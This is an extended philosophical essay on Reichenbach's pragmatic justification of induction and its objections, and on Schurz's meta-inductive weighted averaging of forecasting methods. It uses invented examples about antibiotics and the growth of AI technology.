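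Counting hits does not avoid the problem of growth that stops, either. Suppose a forecaster uses average growth so far, with a margin of 25%, to make yearly predictions for the same technology, which doubles every year for ten years and then stays the same. The forecasts for years 2 to 10 are all hits. Those for years 11 to 32 are all misses, because average growth falls so slowly. Every forecast from year 33 onwards is a hit, so the proportion of hits has the limit 1, the highest possible, despite 22 consecutive misses after growth stopped.

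## The case that the argument proves too little

A technology that stops improving is an awkward case for Reichenbach's argument, but critics also object to the argument when it is applied to the series he designed it for, such as coin tosses and the results of medical treatments. Kelly (1991) reported that almost no philosophers still supported it. Few critics deny that the straight rule finds the limit of a frequency if there is one, but most argue that this result is too weak to justify the predictions people actually make.

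### The long run

Suppose an antibiotic cures 800 of the first 1,000 patients who take it. The bacteria then become resistant, and the drug fails in the next 9,000. After 1,000 patients, the straight rule gives 0.8 as the long-run frequency of cures, but after 10,000 the proportion is 0.08, and if the failures continue, the limit is zero. The first 1,000 results don't rule this out, and a longer record wouldn't rule out a similar change later.

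According to Schurz, the philosophers John Lenz and Nicholas Rescher denied that the straight rule is a method of finding limits. Someone who follows the rule may already be very close to the limit but can never tell, whereas someone who finds their keys knows it and stops looking. BonJour and Salmon complained that the argument puts almost no constraint on short-run predictions, which are the ones people make and need to justify.

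A statistician would attach a margin of error to the figure of 0.8, about 0.025 either way for 1,000 patients at the usual 95% level. This calculation assumes that every patient has the same chance of a cure, independently of the others, an assumption that fails once resistance spreads. Even when the assumption holds, the mathematics shows only that most samples of this size come close to the true proportion. As Henderson explains, concluding that a particular sample is probably close to it requires prior probabilities for the possible proportions.

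Reichenbach's practical limits do not help much here, because they depend on how long the series runs. The practical limit is about 0.8 for doctors who stop after 1,000 patients and close to zero for those who go on to 100,000. Schurz also rejects Reichenbach's comparison with the ideal lines of geometry. A thin pencil line is closer to a line without width than a thick one is, but a long record need not be closer to the limit than a short one.

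Briesen accepts that nobody ever knows whether the estimate has reached the limit, but attributes this to the open-endedness of science rather than to the rule. If there is a limit, the rule will still find it. *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* compares convergence with consistency to answer the economist John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead. Consistency is worth having because inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, even though consistent beliefs may all be false. Similarly, estimates that would never converge are flawed, even if convergence alone achieves little.

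The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and holds that a method with no guarantee of success in the long run will not succeed in the short run either. Such a method plausibly has no short-run guarantee, but it can still succeed. Someone who always estimates 0.7, whatever the data, will do very well with a drug that helps 70% of patients, despite having no guarantee of finding any other limit.

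Salmon tried to connect long-run frequencies with single cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon*, he advised placing each case in the broadest homogeneous class, meaning the largest group that no relevant factor divides further. If a drug cures 90% of young patients and 60% of old ones, a doctor should use the figure for the patient's age group, not the figure for all patients. The doctor should not narrow the group further to young patients with brown eyes, because eye colour makes no difference and a smaller group provides less evidence. This advice helps the doctor choose which frequency to use, but it assumes that the observed frequency is near its limit. In the antibiotic example, the date of treatment is a relevant factor, but after 1,000 patients there are still no data on later dates.

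### Rival rules

Reichenbach acknowledged that his proof also covers the asymptotic rules, which adjust the observed proportion by an amount that shrinks to zero as the number of trials grows. One such rule subtracts 5/n from the proportion after n trials, but never goes below zero.

| Successes | Trials | Straight rule | Rule that subtracts 5/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
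| 800 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.795 |

After ten trials, one rule implies that success is common and the other that it is fairly rare, yet Reichenbach's argument supports both equally. Rival rules can be far more extreme. Nielsen and Wofsey point out in *Speed-Optimal Induction and Dynamic Coherence* that a person can choose any estimates for a finite number of possible records, follow the straight rule for the rest, and still be sure of finding the limit.

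Reichenbach gave two reasons for preferring the straight rule. The first was its descriptive simplicity, or convenience, but Salmon objected that convenience can settle a choice only between descriptions that agree about the facts, and estimates of 0.8 and 0.3 disagree. The second was the risk that an arbitrary correction would delay convergence, but a correction could also speed it up. If the true limit is 0.3, the rule that subtracts 5/n is right at the tenth trial, while the straight rule's estimate of 0.8 is off by 0.5. Nobody can say whether a correction is more likely to delay convergence or speed it up without knowing something about the limit.

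Briesen defends the straight rule as more fundamental, because the other rules work only by gradually approaching it. But that is no evidence that 0.8 is closer to the truth than 0.3. *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* instead accepts the rival rules. Classical logic has many sets of axioms that all permit the same inferences, and any of them will do. Similarly, a person who wants to find limits should follow some rule that finds them, and it does not matter which. This saves Reichenbach's conclusion, but only for people who don't care what the estimate is after ten trials.

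### Salmon's repairs

Salmon looked for further conditions that would exclude every rule but Reichenbach's. He began with what he called normalizing conditions, which require that no estimate be negative and that the estimates for the possible outcomes add up to one. The rule that subtracts 5/n violates these conditions when we apply it to both successes and failures. After 8 successes and 2 failures, it gives 0.3 for success and zero for failure, which add up to 0.3 instead of one.

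A defender of the rule could subtract 5/n only from the proportion of successes and assign the remainder to failure, giving 0.3 and 0.7. The result then depends on which outcome people call a success. If 8 of 10 patients survive, a doctor who counts survivors will estimate a survival rate of 0.3, while a colleague who counts deaths will estimate a death rate of zero. Salmon's second condition, linguistic invariance, excludes such rules because the two doctors have the same evidence and only describe it differently.

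Linguistic invariance also excludes some respectable rules. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed estimating the frequency as (m + 1)/(n + 2) when there are two possible outcomes, which gives 0.75 after 8 successes in 10. The denominator becomes n + 3 when there are three outcomes. If doctors divide the failures into patients who stayed the same and patients who got worse, the estimate for success falls to 9/13, or about 0.69, even though there are still 8 successes in 10. Laplace's rule belongs to a large family that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied, and Salmon showed in 1961 that linguistic invariance excludes every member except the straight rule.

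In *Salmon's Vindication*, Hacking (1965) doubted that these conditions were enough to justify the straight rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he showed a symmetry condition was also needed, which requires that the order of the results make no difference. For example, a rule that counts the latest result twice gives an estimate of 8/11 (0.73) after eight successes followed by two failures, but 9/11 (0.82) after two failures followed by eight successes. This rule converges, its estimates add up to one, and it gives the same answers however we name or subdivide the outcomes, so only the symmetry condition excludes it.

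Symmetry is a sensible assumption for draws from an urn with replacement, but much less so for the antibiotic, because a run of recent failures may be the first sign of resistance. Salmon believed that all probabilities come from observed frequencies, so he took the claim that order is irrelevant to be a factual claim about the series. He conceded that Reichenbach's rule was for people who have no results from earlier inductions to support such a claim.

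In *Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction*, Salmon (1991) nevertheless maintained that the programme could succeed. He now proposed adopting symmetry as a hypothesis, a sort of wager, and then testing it. One could test it by comparing the earlier and later parts of a record, but this requires a rule for deciding what the comparison implies about future cases. Someone who gives recent results more weight may draw a different conclusion from the same comparison. So it is unclear whether the test could favour the straight rule without assuming it.

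Brian Skyrms had attacked linguistic invariance from another direction in 1965, using Goodman's paradox. The straight rule can give conflicting answers if we allow strange enough descriptions. Suppose we call a result "steady" if it is a success in the first ten trials or a failure in any later one. After 8 successes in 10 trials, 8 of the 10 results are also steady, so the straight rule gives 0.8 as the limit for both. But if 80% of results are steady in the long run, only 20% are successes. Skyrms argued that restricting the predicates, as Salmon proposed, would not rescue rules like Reichenbach's, and that Reichenbach's case for making limits the aim of induction relied on predicates that lead to similar paradoxes.

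### Speed

Speed seems a natural way to choose among the many rules that reach the limit, but no rule is fastest for every series. A rule with an odd correction will be faster whenever the early results are misleading in a way that the correction happens to offset. Cory Juhl therefore used a weaker standard in 1994. One rule is faster than another if it comes within some margin of error, and stays there, sooner than the other for at least one series, and the other never does so first for any series or margin. A convergent rule is speed-optimal if no convergent rule is faster. Juhl proved that the straight rule is speed-optimal and that infinitely many asymptotic rules are not.

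Nielsen and Wofsey give an example of a rule that fails. It agrees with the straight rule except that it gives 0.5 after two failures in a row at the start. After one initial failure it gives zero, but its next estimate will be 0.5 whatever the second result, because one failure and one success also give 0.5. Changing that zero to 0.5 makes the rule faster for some series and slower for none. For example, if failures and successes alternate forever, starting with a failure, the amended rule is within 0.2 of the limit from the first trial, and the original only from the second.

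But Juhl's result does not single out the straight rule. Any convergent rule is speed-optimal if it never lowers its estimate of success after a success or raises it after a failure. The rule that subtracts 5/n meets this condition, and so does a rule that starts from imaginary observations. For example, no convergent rule is faster than one that starts as if 990 failures had already occurred, even though that rule estimates 0.008 after 8 successes in 10 trials.

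Juhl left open whether speed-optimality puts any limits on short-run estimates, and suggested that the main intuitive objection to Reichenbach would be answered if it did. Nielsen and Wofsey proved that it does. A speed-optimal rule must be dynamically coherent, meaning that each estimate lies between the two estimates that could follow it, or equals one of them. This excludes a rule that gives an estimate of 0.5 now but 0.6 after the next trial whatever its result. But any finite set of estimates that meets the condition can be part of a speed-optimal rule.

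The condition is weaker than Juhl's remark might suggest. The theorem implies that someone could answer one half for the first million trials regardless of the results, or use the counterinductive rule for those trials, and still be following a speed-optimal rule. Dynamic coherence makes a person's estimates fit together over time without making them fit the observations.

Learning theory, a mathematical field that Kelly traces back to Reichenbach, does better with laws that have no exceptions. Suppose the question is whether all ravens are black. People who say yes until they see a raven of another colour will change their minds at most once. People who start by saying no must at some point switch to yes to be right if all ravens are black, and they may then have to switch back. Henderson reports that the usual inductive method is the only one that reaches the truth as efficiently as possible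 with the fewest changes of mind. Frequencies are harder because no single observation refutes an estimated frequency of 0.8.

### The clairvoyant

Briesen considers the possibility of a clairvoyant the most damaging objection. Even if the proportion of people who die after eating death caps never settled, a clairvoyant might know whether the next person to eat one would die. This is a counterexample to premise 4 if success means predicting events.

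Schurz's version of the objection applies even if nature is uniform. Someone who knows the limiting frequency of heads for a fair coin will still call only about half the tosses correctly, while a seer could call them all. Some possible method would therefore predict events better than induction does. Salmon's table doesn't show this difference because it records only whether a method succeeds, not how well.

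Reichenbach claimed that induction succeeds if any method does, so a merely possible exception, such as a seer, is enough to refute the claim. Some ordinary people also make forecasts that do not depend on the series in question. An employee who has tested next year's product, for example, may predict its performance better than anyone who extends the record of earlier products.

Briesen notices an exception to Reichenbach's reply that a reliable seer's successes would themselves form a series with a limit. A seer whose success rate drifted back and forth between 81% and 99% forever would be reliable by any ordinary standard, but the rate would have no limit. Briesen suggests either refusing to call such a seer reliable or accepting a looser definition of a limit, which requires the rate only to stay within some fixed margin, such as 9 percentage points either side of 90%. The looser definition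 seems good enough for practical purposes, so the exception only slightly weakens Reichenbach's reply.

Skyrms raised a more serious difficulty in 1975. Suppose we learn by induction that the seer is nearly always right. This is method-level induction, whereas Reichenbach set out to vindicate object-level induction, which concerns events. A doctor who predicts deaths from the record of past poisonings will still do worse than the seer. Adopting the seer's predictions would improve the doctor's results, but would mean giving up object-level induction. Later work on meta-induction addresses how someone who recognises a better method can also predict as well as it does.

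### Suspending judgment

Reichenbach compared induction with other methods of prediction, but people can also decline to predict. Briesen points out that inquiry must aim to avoid false beliefs as well as to gain true ones, since people could hold as many true beliefs as possible by believing everything. The aim of avoiding false beliefs makes suspending judgment a serious alternative.

| Policy | The frequency has a limit | The frequency has no limit |
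|---|---|---|
| Follow the straight rule | Errors at first, then estimates within any chosen margin | Errors without end |
| Suspend judgment | No errors, but nothing learned | No errors, and nothing to learn |

The straight rule is better if there is a limit, and suspending judgment is better if there is none, so the choice between them depends on how likely a limit is and how bad errors are. Reichenbach's argument therefore no longer has the advantage of working without a view about how likely a limit is.

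Briesen thinks the only available reply is that people have to make predictions to survive, so they often cannot suspend judgment. He concedes that this reason is practical and does not concern truth, which makes the vindication pragmatic in a second sense. The reply is convincing for predictions about food and medicine but weaker for optional forecasts, and it does not account for the harm of acting on a wrong forecast.

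People can also suspend judgment by degrees. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours for AI time horizons was less informative than a single figure but less likely to be wrong. A more sceptical forecaster might have given a range of 5 to 200 hours. Reichenbach let the user choose the margin around an estimate, so his argument gives no reason to prefer the narrower range.

### Reasons to act and reasons to believe

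BonJour holds that justifying a belief means giving a reason to think it is likely to be true. Reichenbach's vindication gives no such reason, so in the passage Shaffer quotes, BonJour finds it hard to see the vindication as a solution to Hume's problem at all. Similarly, a patient who learns that an operation is the only hope has an excellent reason to agree to it but no reason to expect to recover. This objection would stand even if Reichenbach's defenders could answer all the others.

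Briesen replies in part that the straight rule is a means to true beliefs, not to money or comfort, so the reason for following it is still connected with truth, but the connection is rather loose. A student who does not know the answer to an exam question should guess if there is no penalty for wrong answers. The student is trying to give the true answer, but has no reason to believe the guess.

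Reichenbach's defenders can ask where a better reason would come from. Shaffer argues that Reichenbach was working out the consequences of a strict empiricism that recognises only particular things and events. On that view, Hume's argument leaves no basis for inferring that inductive conclusions are likely to be true. Bertrand Russell wanted such a basis and had to add five postulates about the world to get it. Salmon objected that relying on postulates nobody can justify makes scientific method "a matter of faith". BonJour's complaint therefore identifies a real limitation, but many rival solutions avoid it only by assuming something that Reichenbach refused to assume.

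The limitation matters for forecasts that include probabilities. Cotra, for example, assigned a 60% probability to the true figure falling within the range. The vindication might support using the central estimate as a posit, but it doesn't support the 60%. In Reichenbach's terms, that figure would be the weight of an appraised posit, and calculating it would require knowing how often similar forecasts had been right.

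### Which objections matter most for a short series

BonJour's complaint applies equally to records of any length. So does the clairvoyant objection, because it concerns what is possible, but Reichenbach's reply to it depends on the record's length. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of calling ten coin tosses correctly. If a thousand people guess, at least one will probably look clairvoyant, and showing by induction that this person was only lucky will take a longer record.

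A short record makes suspending judgment more attractive, because the forecaster has seen less evidence that there is any regularity to find. It also makes the long-run objection more pressing. Reichenbach's guarantee sets no date by which induction will succeed, and a forecaster with seven annual measurements usually wants to predict the eighth or the tenth, not the thousandth.

Rival rules are probably the greatest difficulty, because their forecasts differ most when there are few observations. Suppose a technology improved by 1.5 doublings a year for six years and by 3 doublings in the seventh. The plain average is about 1.7 doublings a year, which implies growth by a factor of 3.3 next year. A rule that counts the latest year six times gives 2.25 doublings, or a factor of 4.8. Both rules converge to the same limit if average growth has one. If there had been 99 years at 1.5 doublings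 before the year at 3, their forecasts would have been nearly the same, at factors of 2.9 and 3.0.

With seven years of data the choice matters a lot, and Salmon's conditions do not settle it. Symmetry would favour the plain average, because it forbids giving a year extra weight for being recent. But forecasters who disagree about a trend often disagree about whether the latest year marks a lasting change, and imposing symmetry assumes that those who think it does are wrong. Without symmetry, Reichenbach's argument supports the factor of 3.3 no better than it supports 4.8.

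## The case for moving induction up to forecasting methods

Someone who cannot choose between growth factors of 3.3 and 4.8 can consult both forecasters, record how well each one does, and give more weight to whichever has been more accurate. Reichenbach left this idea unfinished. Schurz develops it by combining the forecasts of competing methods, and Briesen by using the straight rule to find out which methods are reliable.

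### Why copying the winner can fail

Schurz treats forecasting as a prediction game with an endless sequence of events and a finite pool of methods. Each event is a number between 0 and 1, and in every round each method predicts the next event with a number in the same range. The loss is the distance between the prediction and the event, and the score is 1 minus the loss, so a prediction of 0.7 for an event of 0.5 has a loss of 0.2 and a score of 0.8. A method's success rate is its average score so far. Another player, the meta-inductivist, sees the predictions and past scores of all the methods before making a prediction.

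Briesen shows that the obvious strategy for a meta-inductivist, copying the latest winner, can fail every time. Suppose an optimist predicts every year that a technology will improve faster than the year before, and a pessimist always predicts that it will improve more slowly. If progress speeds up in odd years and slows down in even years, each is right half the time. Someone who copies whoever was right last year will follow the optimist in year 2 and the pessimist in year 3, and will be wrong every year from year 2 on.

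Copying the method with the best overall record is safer, but Schurz points out that this strategy fails against methods that start to do badly as soon as someone copies them. Briesen also reports Schurz's more general result that no strategy of following one favourite method at a time is optimal.

### Averaging instead of copying

Schurz's solution, taken from machine learning, is to average the predictions and give more weight to methods with better records. After n rounds with m methods, a method with total score S has weight e^(η × S), where η = √(8 ln(m)/(n + 1)) and ln is the natural logarithm. The meta-inductivist multiplies each prediction by its method's weight, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the weights. If one method's total score is ahead of another's by D, its weight is e^(η × D) times as large, so a method that keeps losing soon has almost no influence. Since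 η shrinks as n grows, a single round matters less and less.

In the example of the optimist and the pessimist, we code faster progress as 1 and slower progress as 0. The meta-inductivist's average forecast starts at 0.5 and returns to it whenever the two have equal records, which gives a loss of 0.5. In even years the optimist is ahead but about to be wrong, so the loss is larger, though it shrinks from 0.84 in year 2 to 0.56 by year 100. Over the first 100 years the meta-inductivist's success rate is about 0.45, while the optimist and the pessimist each have 0.5 and the person who copies the latest winner has almost zero.

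Schurz's theorem generalises this result. After n rounds, the meta-inductivist's success rate is at least

(success rate of the best method) − 1.78 × √(ln(m)/n).

Regret is the amount by which the meta-inductivist falls short of the best method. The bound on regret shrinks to zero as n increases, so in the long run the meta-inductivist does at least as well as every method in the pool. The theorem covers any convex loss function, meaning one where the loss of an average prediction is never greater than the average loss of the individual predictions.

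The proof does not require the events to be uniform. It holds even if the frequencies never converge, the best method keeps changing forever, or the pool includes a clairvoyant, whose success the meta-inductivist would soon share. This answers Skyrms's 1975 objection, because the meta-inductivist predicts the events themselves as well as recognising who is good at predicting them.

This guarantee is possible only because the theorem compares the meta-inductivist with the methods in the pool. No method could match every possible rival, because for any method we can describe a sequence of events that it always predicts wrongly and another method that always predicts that sequence correctly. An employee who has secretly tested next year's product may still beat the meta-inductivist, who has no access to the employee's forecasts.

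Schurz also applies the theorem to Reichenbach's practical limits. For example, we can divide a series of patients into blocks of 100 and use each method to predict the proportion of cures in the next block. These proportions are numbers between 0 and 1, so they can serve as the events of the game. The meta-inductivist then has a guarantee about frequencies in finite stretches of time, which Reichenbach wanted but could not prove. However, 6,000 patients provide only 60 rounds.

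### What the guarantee is worth after a few measurements

For a pool of four methods, the formula gives the values in the middle column below. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, Schurz (2024) explains that the formula simplifies a slightly tighter bound, √(2 ln(m)/n) + √(ln(m)/8)/n, which gives the values in the right column.

| Rounds | Largest possible regret (simple formula) | Largest possible regret (tighter formula) |
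|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 600 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Success rates range from 0 to 1, so with a possible regret of 0.86, the simple formula guarantees the meta-inductivist a success rate of only 0.14, even if one of the methods has predicted perfectly for six rounds. Predicting 0.5 every time guarantees a success rate of at least 0.5, since that prediction is never wrong by more than 0.5. With four methods, the simple formula guarantees more than this only after 18 rounds, and then only if the best method has been nearly perfect.

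The theorem therefore provides hardly any protection for a young technology with six annual measurements. Monthly measurements would supply 60 rounds in five years, but the guarantee would then apply to forecasts one month ahead. People who forecast a year ahead, and wait for each result before making the next forecast, would need 60 years to complete as many rounds.

These figures describe the worst case, however, and the actual regret may be much smaller.

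### Four forecasters

Suppose a technology has doubled twice a year for four years, and everyone agrees that it will never improve by more than four doublings in a year. Dividing each year's doublings by four gives a number between 0 and 1, as the game requires. The pool contains four forecasters:

- The trend forecaster predicts the average growth so far, which is two doublings at the start.
- The no-change forecaster always predicts zero doublings.
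- The slowdown forecaster predicts half of what the trend forecaster does.
- A panel of experts predicts three doublings in each of the first three years. In year 4 it concludes that the technology has reached a physical limit, and predicts zero from then on.

The technology keeps doubling twice a year for three more years and then stops growing. The table shows each forecaster's weight at the start of each year and the resulting forecast. The weights are scaled to add up to 1, apart from rounding.

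| Year | Trend | No change | Slowdown | Panel | Combined forecast (doublings) | Actual growth (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.9 | 0 |

The trend forecaster's loss in year 1 is zero, and the panel's is 0.25, because it was wrong by one doubling out of four. Since η is 2.35 after one round, the trend forecaster's weight in year 2 is e^(2.35 × 0.25), or 1.8, times the panel's. By year 4, around when growth stops, the trend forecaster has more weight than the other three together. The panel correctly predicts the stop, but it has little weight because of its earlier mistakes. The panel doesn't have the largest weight until year 6, when its weight is 0.38.

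After five years the success rates are 0.85 for the panel, 0.81 for the trend forecaster, 0.76 for the slowdown forecaster and 0.70 for the no-change forecaster. The meta-inductivist has 0.84, so its regret is 0.01, well below the simple formula's upper bound of 0.94. Averaging worked well overall despite the large error in year 4, but it could not have provided any warning that growth was about to stop, because the weights depend only on the past.

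A combined forecast also always lies between the lowest and the highest forecast in the pool. If growth had jumped to four doublings, every forecast would have been too low, and so would the average. Schurz (*In Search for Optimal Methods*, 2023) accepts that meta-induction cannot succeed without competent methods to draw on, and recommends applying it to a set of methods that people keep trying to improve. He also advises people who believe they already know which method suits their situation to put that method in the pool instead of relying on it alone. Someone convinced that growth is exponential, for example, would include the exponential forecast. If they are right, the average will soon do nearly as well as that forecast, and if they are wrong, the average will give more weight to the other methods.

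Some questions, such as whether a product will meet a target, require a yes or no, so an average can't be the answer. For these, Schurz proposes a group of meta-inductivists who divide their answers in proportion to the methods' weights. If methods with 70% of the weight predict yes, seven out of ten members predict yes. The group's average success then comes close to that of the best method, but a person who has to give one answer may do worse.

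### Briesen's alternative

Briesen keeps Reichenbach's straight rule but applies it to the success of methods. He calls a method reliable if the limit of its proportion of correct predictions is above some threshold, such as 0.8. His argument then follows Reichenbach's:

1. Either some method is reliable or none is.
2. If a method is reliable, its hit rate has a limit above 0.8, and anyone who keeps applying the straight rule to its record will find that limit.
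3. If no method is reliable, no procedure will find a reliable one.

The straight rule will therefore find a reliable method if anything can. The clairvoyant is not a counterexample to the third premise, because consulting a reliable clairvoyant is itself a reliable method. Briesen then adds the empirical claim that inductive methods have a better record in our world than methods like soothsaying. He thinks this avoids Hume's circle because the argument for applying the straight rule to methods does not depend on experience.

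Briesen's approach requires no averaging and no predictions between 0 and 1. It can also assess methods for discovering general laws, by counting how many of their proposed laws turn out to be false, whereas Schurz's original game covers only predictions of particular events. Briesen argues that Schurz's success makes ordinary induction look unnecessary, because scientists could switch to the weighted average. He hopes a simpler argument will convince more people who distrust science.

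Briesen concedes that his argument inherits Reichenbach's problems with the long run and with rival rules. He thinks Schurz avoids both problems, because only one version of the weighted average is optimal in the short run. Schurz claims only that this version has the best worst-case guarantee, and notes that other versions do slightly better when events are regular.

The four forecasters show why these problems matter when the record is short. If a forecast counts as a hit when it is within half a doubling, the trend forecaster has three hits in five years, the panel and the no-change forecaster have two each, and the slowdown forecaster has none. If the margin is one doubling, the panel and the slowdown forecaster have five hits each, and the trend forecaster still has three. The straight rule therefore ranks the trend forecaster first under the narrower margin, but below the panel and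 the slowdown forecaster under the wider one.

Counting hits also does not determine what to predict when several reliable methods disagree. Briesen suggests following the best one and switching only when a rival is clearly ahead, but following a single method loses Schurz's guarantee. Schurz's repair therefore seems the better of the two for forecasting a new technology, since a forecaster who needs a number for next year has little use for the ability to assess general laws.

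### Choosing the scale and the pool

Schurz's theorem requires events to fall within a bounded range. Bakshi's *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* describes the standard conversion as subtracting the lowest possible value from each measurement and dividing by the width of the range. A growing quantity may have no known highest value, so the forecaster has to choose one. In the invented example, a cap of eight doublings a year instead of four would halve every loss and lower the trend forecaster's weight in year 4 from 0.60 to 0.42. It would also weaken the guarantee by raising the largest possible average regret after 60 rounds from about 1.1 to about 2.2 doublings a year.

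Measuring the level of the technology directly would make the problem worse, because the cap would have to allow for all future growth. If a forecaster measured AI time horizons in hours and set a cap of 10,000, forecasts of 15 and 40 hours would differ by only 0.0025 of the cap. The average would barely distinguish between them for many rounds. Scoring growth in doublings is more sensible, but it reintroduces the choice of scale that Reichenbach's argument could not settle.

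According to Briesen, Eckhart Arnold objected in 2010 that Schurz's result covers only finitely many methods. Schurz replies that people can only ever consider finitely many. But even one family of trend forecasts can be very large, since people can estimate growth from the last two years, the last three, or any other period. Increasing the pool from four methods to 1,000 raises the largest possible regret after 60 rounds from 0.27 to 0.60. That increase is modest for so many methods, but it may be too large for a forecaster with a short record.

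People also invent new methods over time. Sterkenburg (2019) argues in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that Schurz needs a notion of optimality that covers an expanding pool. Schurz has a version of the theorem for pools that grow more slowly than exponentially. Some limit seems necessary because, in the formula for a fixed pool, ln(m)/n would never fall below 0.69 if the number of methods doubled every round. Real forecasting pools are unlikely to grow that fast for long. But a new method starts without a record of live predictions, and it may be the only one that takes into account what is new about a technology.

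Using meta-induction also requires deciding which records to trust. Pitts (2023), in *Does Meta-induction Justify Induction*, asks whether meta-induction might justify something other than induction. His example is religious prophecy, which believers have often defended by its past successes. Schurz replies that stories of fulfilled prophecies do not meet ordinary standards of evidence. The same standards would exclude forecasters who report only their successes, or who work out after the event what their method would have predicted.

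### From the average back to the trend

Schurz wants to justify ordinary induction as well as meta-induction, and argues that a meta-inductivist has good reason to favour inductive methods because they have had the most success so far. In a companion paper, Sterkenburg accepts much of this argument but thinks it requires a very strong assumption about how successful science has been, and that it justifies following induction only for now. The meta-inductivist's weighted average agrees with a method only if that method has nearly all the weight. In the invented pool, the trend forecaster had a perfect record after three years but only 0.60 of the weight. The meta-inductivist predicted 1.4 doublings, and so did not endorse the trend forecaster's prediction of two.

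Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, argues that even close agreement between meta-induction and ordinary induction would not be enough to justify ordinary induction. A coin toss may give the same answer as careful scientific reasoning, but that does not justify predicting by coin toss. She accepts that one method can justify another if they succeed for related reasons. But meta-induction succeeds by drawing on methods such as induction, whereas induction succeeds, if it does, because of how the world is. Ordinary induction could therefore justify meta-induction, but not the other way round. Her objection does not affect people who are content to use the weighted average itself.

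Schurz replies to Sterkenburg that scientific theories, too, are justified only by the evidence so far. He takes more seriously the objection that the original game justifies predictions only for the next round, and he extends the game to events further in the future. The extended game can support generalisations under which the order of events does not affect their probability. This order-independence is a probabilistic version of the symmetry condition that Salmon's programme needed, and anyone who expects a trend break will reject it.

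Bakshi (2025) raises two further problems. The first is how to identify ordinary induction. Extending an exponential curve and extending a straight line are both inductive, so the good record of "induction" does not favour either. The second comes from methods modelled on Goodman's "grue". One such forecaster follows the trend through year 3 and predicts zero growth from year 4. After three years, this forecaster and the trend forecaster both have perfect records, so they have equal weight. If they were the only two in the pool, the combined forecast for year 4 would be one doubling, halfway between their two forecasts.

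Schurz has suggested keeping such methods out of the pool because they are more complex, but Bakshi objects that expecting simpler methods to do better is itself an inductive assumption. Schurz also answers that nobody needs to track every combination of methods. He reports a result that a meta-inductivist who follows only the basic methods can do as well in the long run as any way of switching among them, if the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This is an advance, but the result does not identify the next switch in advance. In the invented example, switching from the trend to no change at the start of year 4 would have avoided all losses, but the scores from the first three years gave no reason to switch.

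### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, seem to contradict Schurz's result. Suppose a technology has met its annual target three years running. One forecaster predicts that it will meet the next target, and another predicts that it will miss. If we give equal weight to both possible outcomes, the two forecasters do equally well on average. More generally, the theorems show that no method of learning from data predicts unseen cases better than any other when averaged evenly over every possible continuation. In *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, Schurz (2016) calls this a radicalised version of Hume's scepticism.

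Schurz argues that there is no contradiction. Averaging uniformly over all infinite sequences of yes-or-no events treats each event like a fair coin toss. It therefore gives total probability zero to the sequences in which meta-induction beats inferior methods in the long run, even though there are infinitely many of them. In a finite game, gains in regular sequences and losses in irregular ones can cancel out on average. Schurz still thinks it is worth accepting a small regret to do well when success is possible and to avoid very large losses when it is not.

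Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, denies that his theorems assume all sequences to be equally probable. He points out that one can average over probability distributions instead, and that for any two methods, loosely speaking, as many distributions favour one as favour the other. Schurz answers that giving equal weight to all distributions amounts to treating all sequences alike. For yes-or-no events, if every probability of a yes between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the expected probability of a yes is one half.

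Neither of them disputes the bound on regret. Wolpert counts it among several known "free lunches", which are possible because his theorems compare methods in isolation, whereas the meta-inductivist's success depends on that of the other methods. He objects to the claim that the bound solves Hume's problem. He adds that scientists consider only a few theories at a time and do not revise them after every observation, so the guarantees are "quite weak" for actual science. The point about revision applies less to forecasters, who can easily update their weights after every measurement. Having only a few methods tightens the bound, but it also makes matching the best of them less of an achievement.

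*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues from the theorems that when people doubt whether their formal framework suits a problem, choosing a higher-level procedure to decide is a choice of the same kind. This applies to the decisions a forecaster must make before using Schurz's theorem, including which methods to admit, how to measure growth and where to set the cap. A forecaster could compare different answers by their past results, but would then need a pool of answers and a way of scoring them. The theorem itself is not undermined, since it holds for any pool of methods and any bounded range.

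## The case that a radically new technology has no usable past

Schurz's weighted average needs a track record for each forecaster, and Reichenbach's rule needs a record of past events. People who call a technology radically new deny that the existing records are relevant to it. If they are right, a better rule will not help, because there are no relevant data to apply it to.

### Knight on decisions without precedent

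The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, argued that even ordinary business decisions can be in this position. He separated three kinds of probability by how well people can group similar cases. Anyone can calculate that a fair die has a one in six chance of showing a four, because the throws are alike except for factors nobody can predict. An insurer can't calculate a building's chance of burning down in this way, but can count the fires in a large group of similar buildings. Some losses are so regular that businesses can treat them as a fixed cost, like wages. A champagne producer, for example, knows that a nearly constant share of the bottles will burst.

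Knight called the remaining kind of probability an estimate. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory can do some calculations, but still has to judge how the venture will turn out. For such judgments, Knight wrote, there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances", because the situation is too unusual for the results of other factory extensions to be much use. He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, which insurers can pool, and kept "uncertainty" for the kind that no one can measure or pool.

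This argument can hold even if the world is regular. Knight thought the world was regular enough for people to know far more about it than they ever will, and that the practical difficulty is deciding which cases are alike. We reason from one case to another by assuming that things similar in some respects will be similar in others. But Knight warned that one thing may remind us of another without sharing any quality that would support an inference. For example, AI may remind people of electricity even if it lacks whatever made electricity spread as it did.

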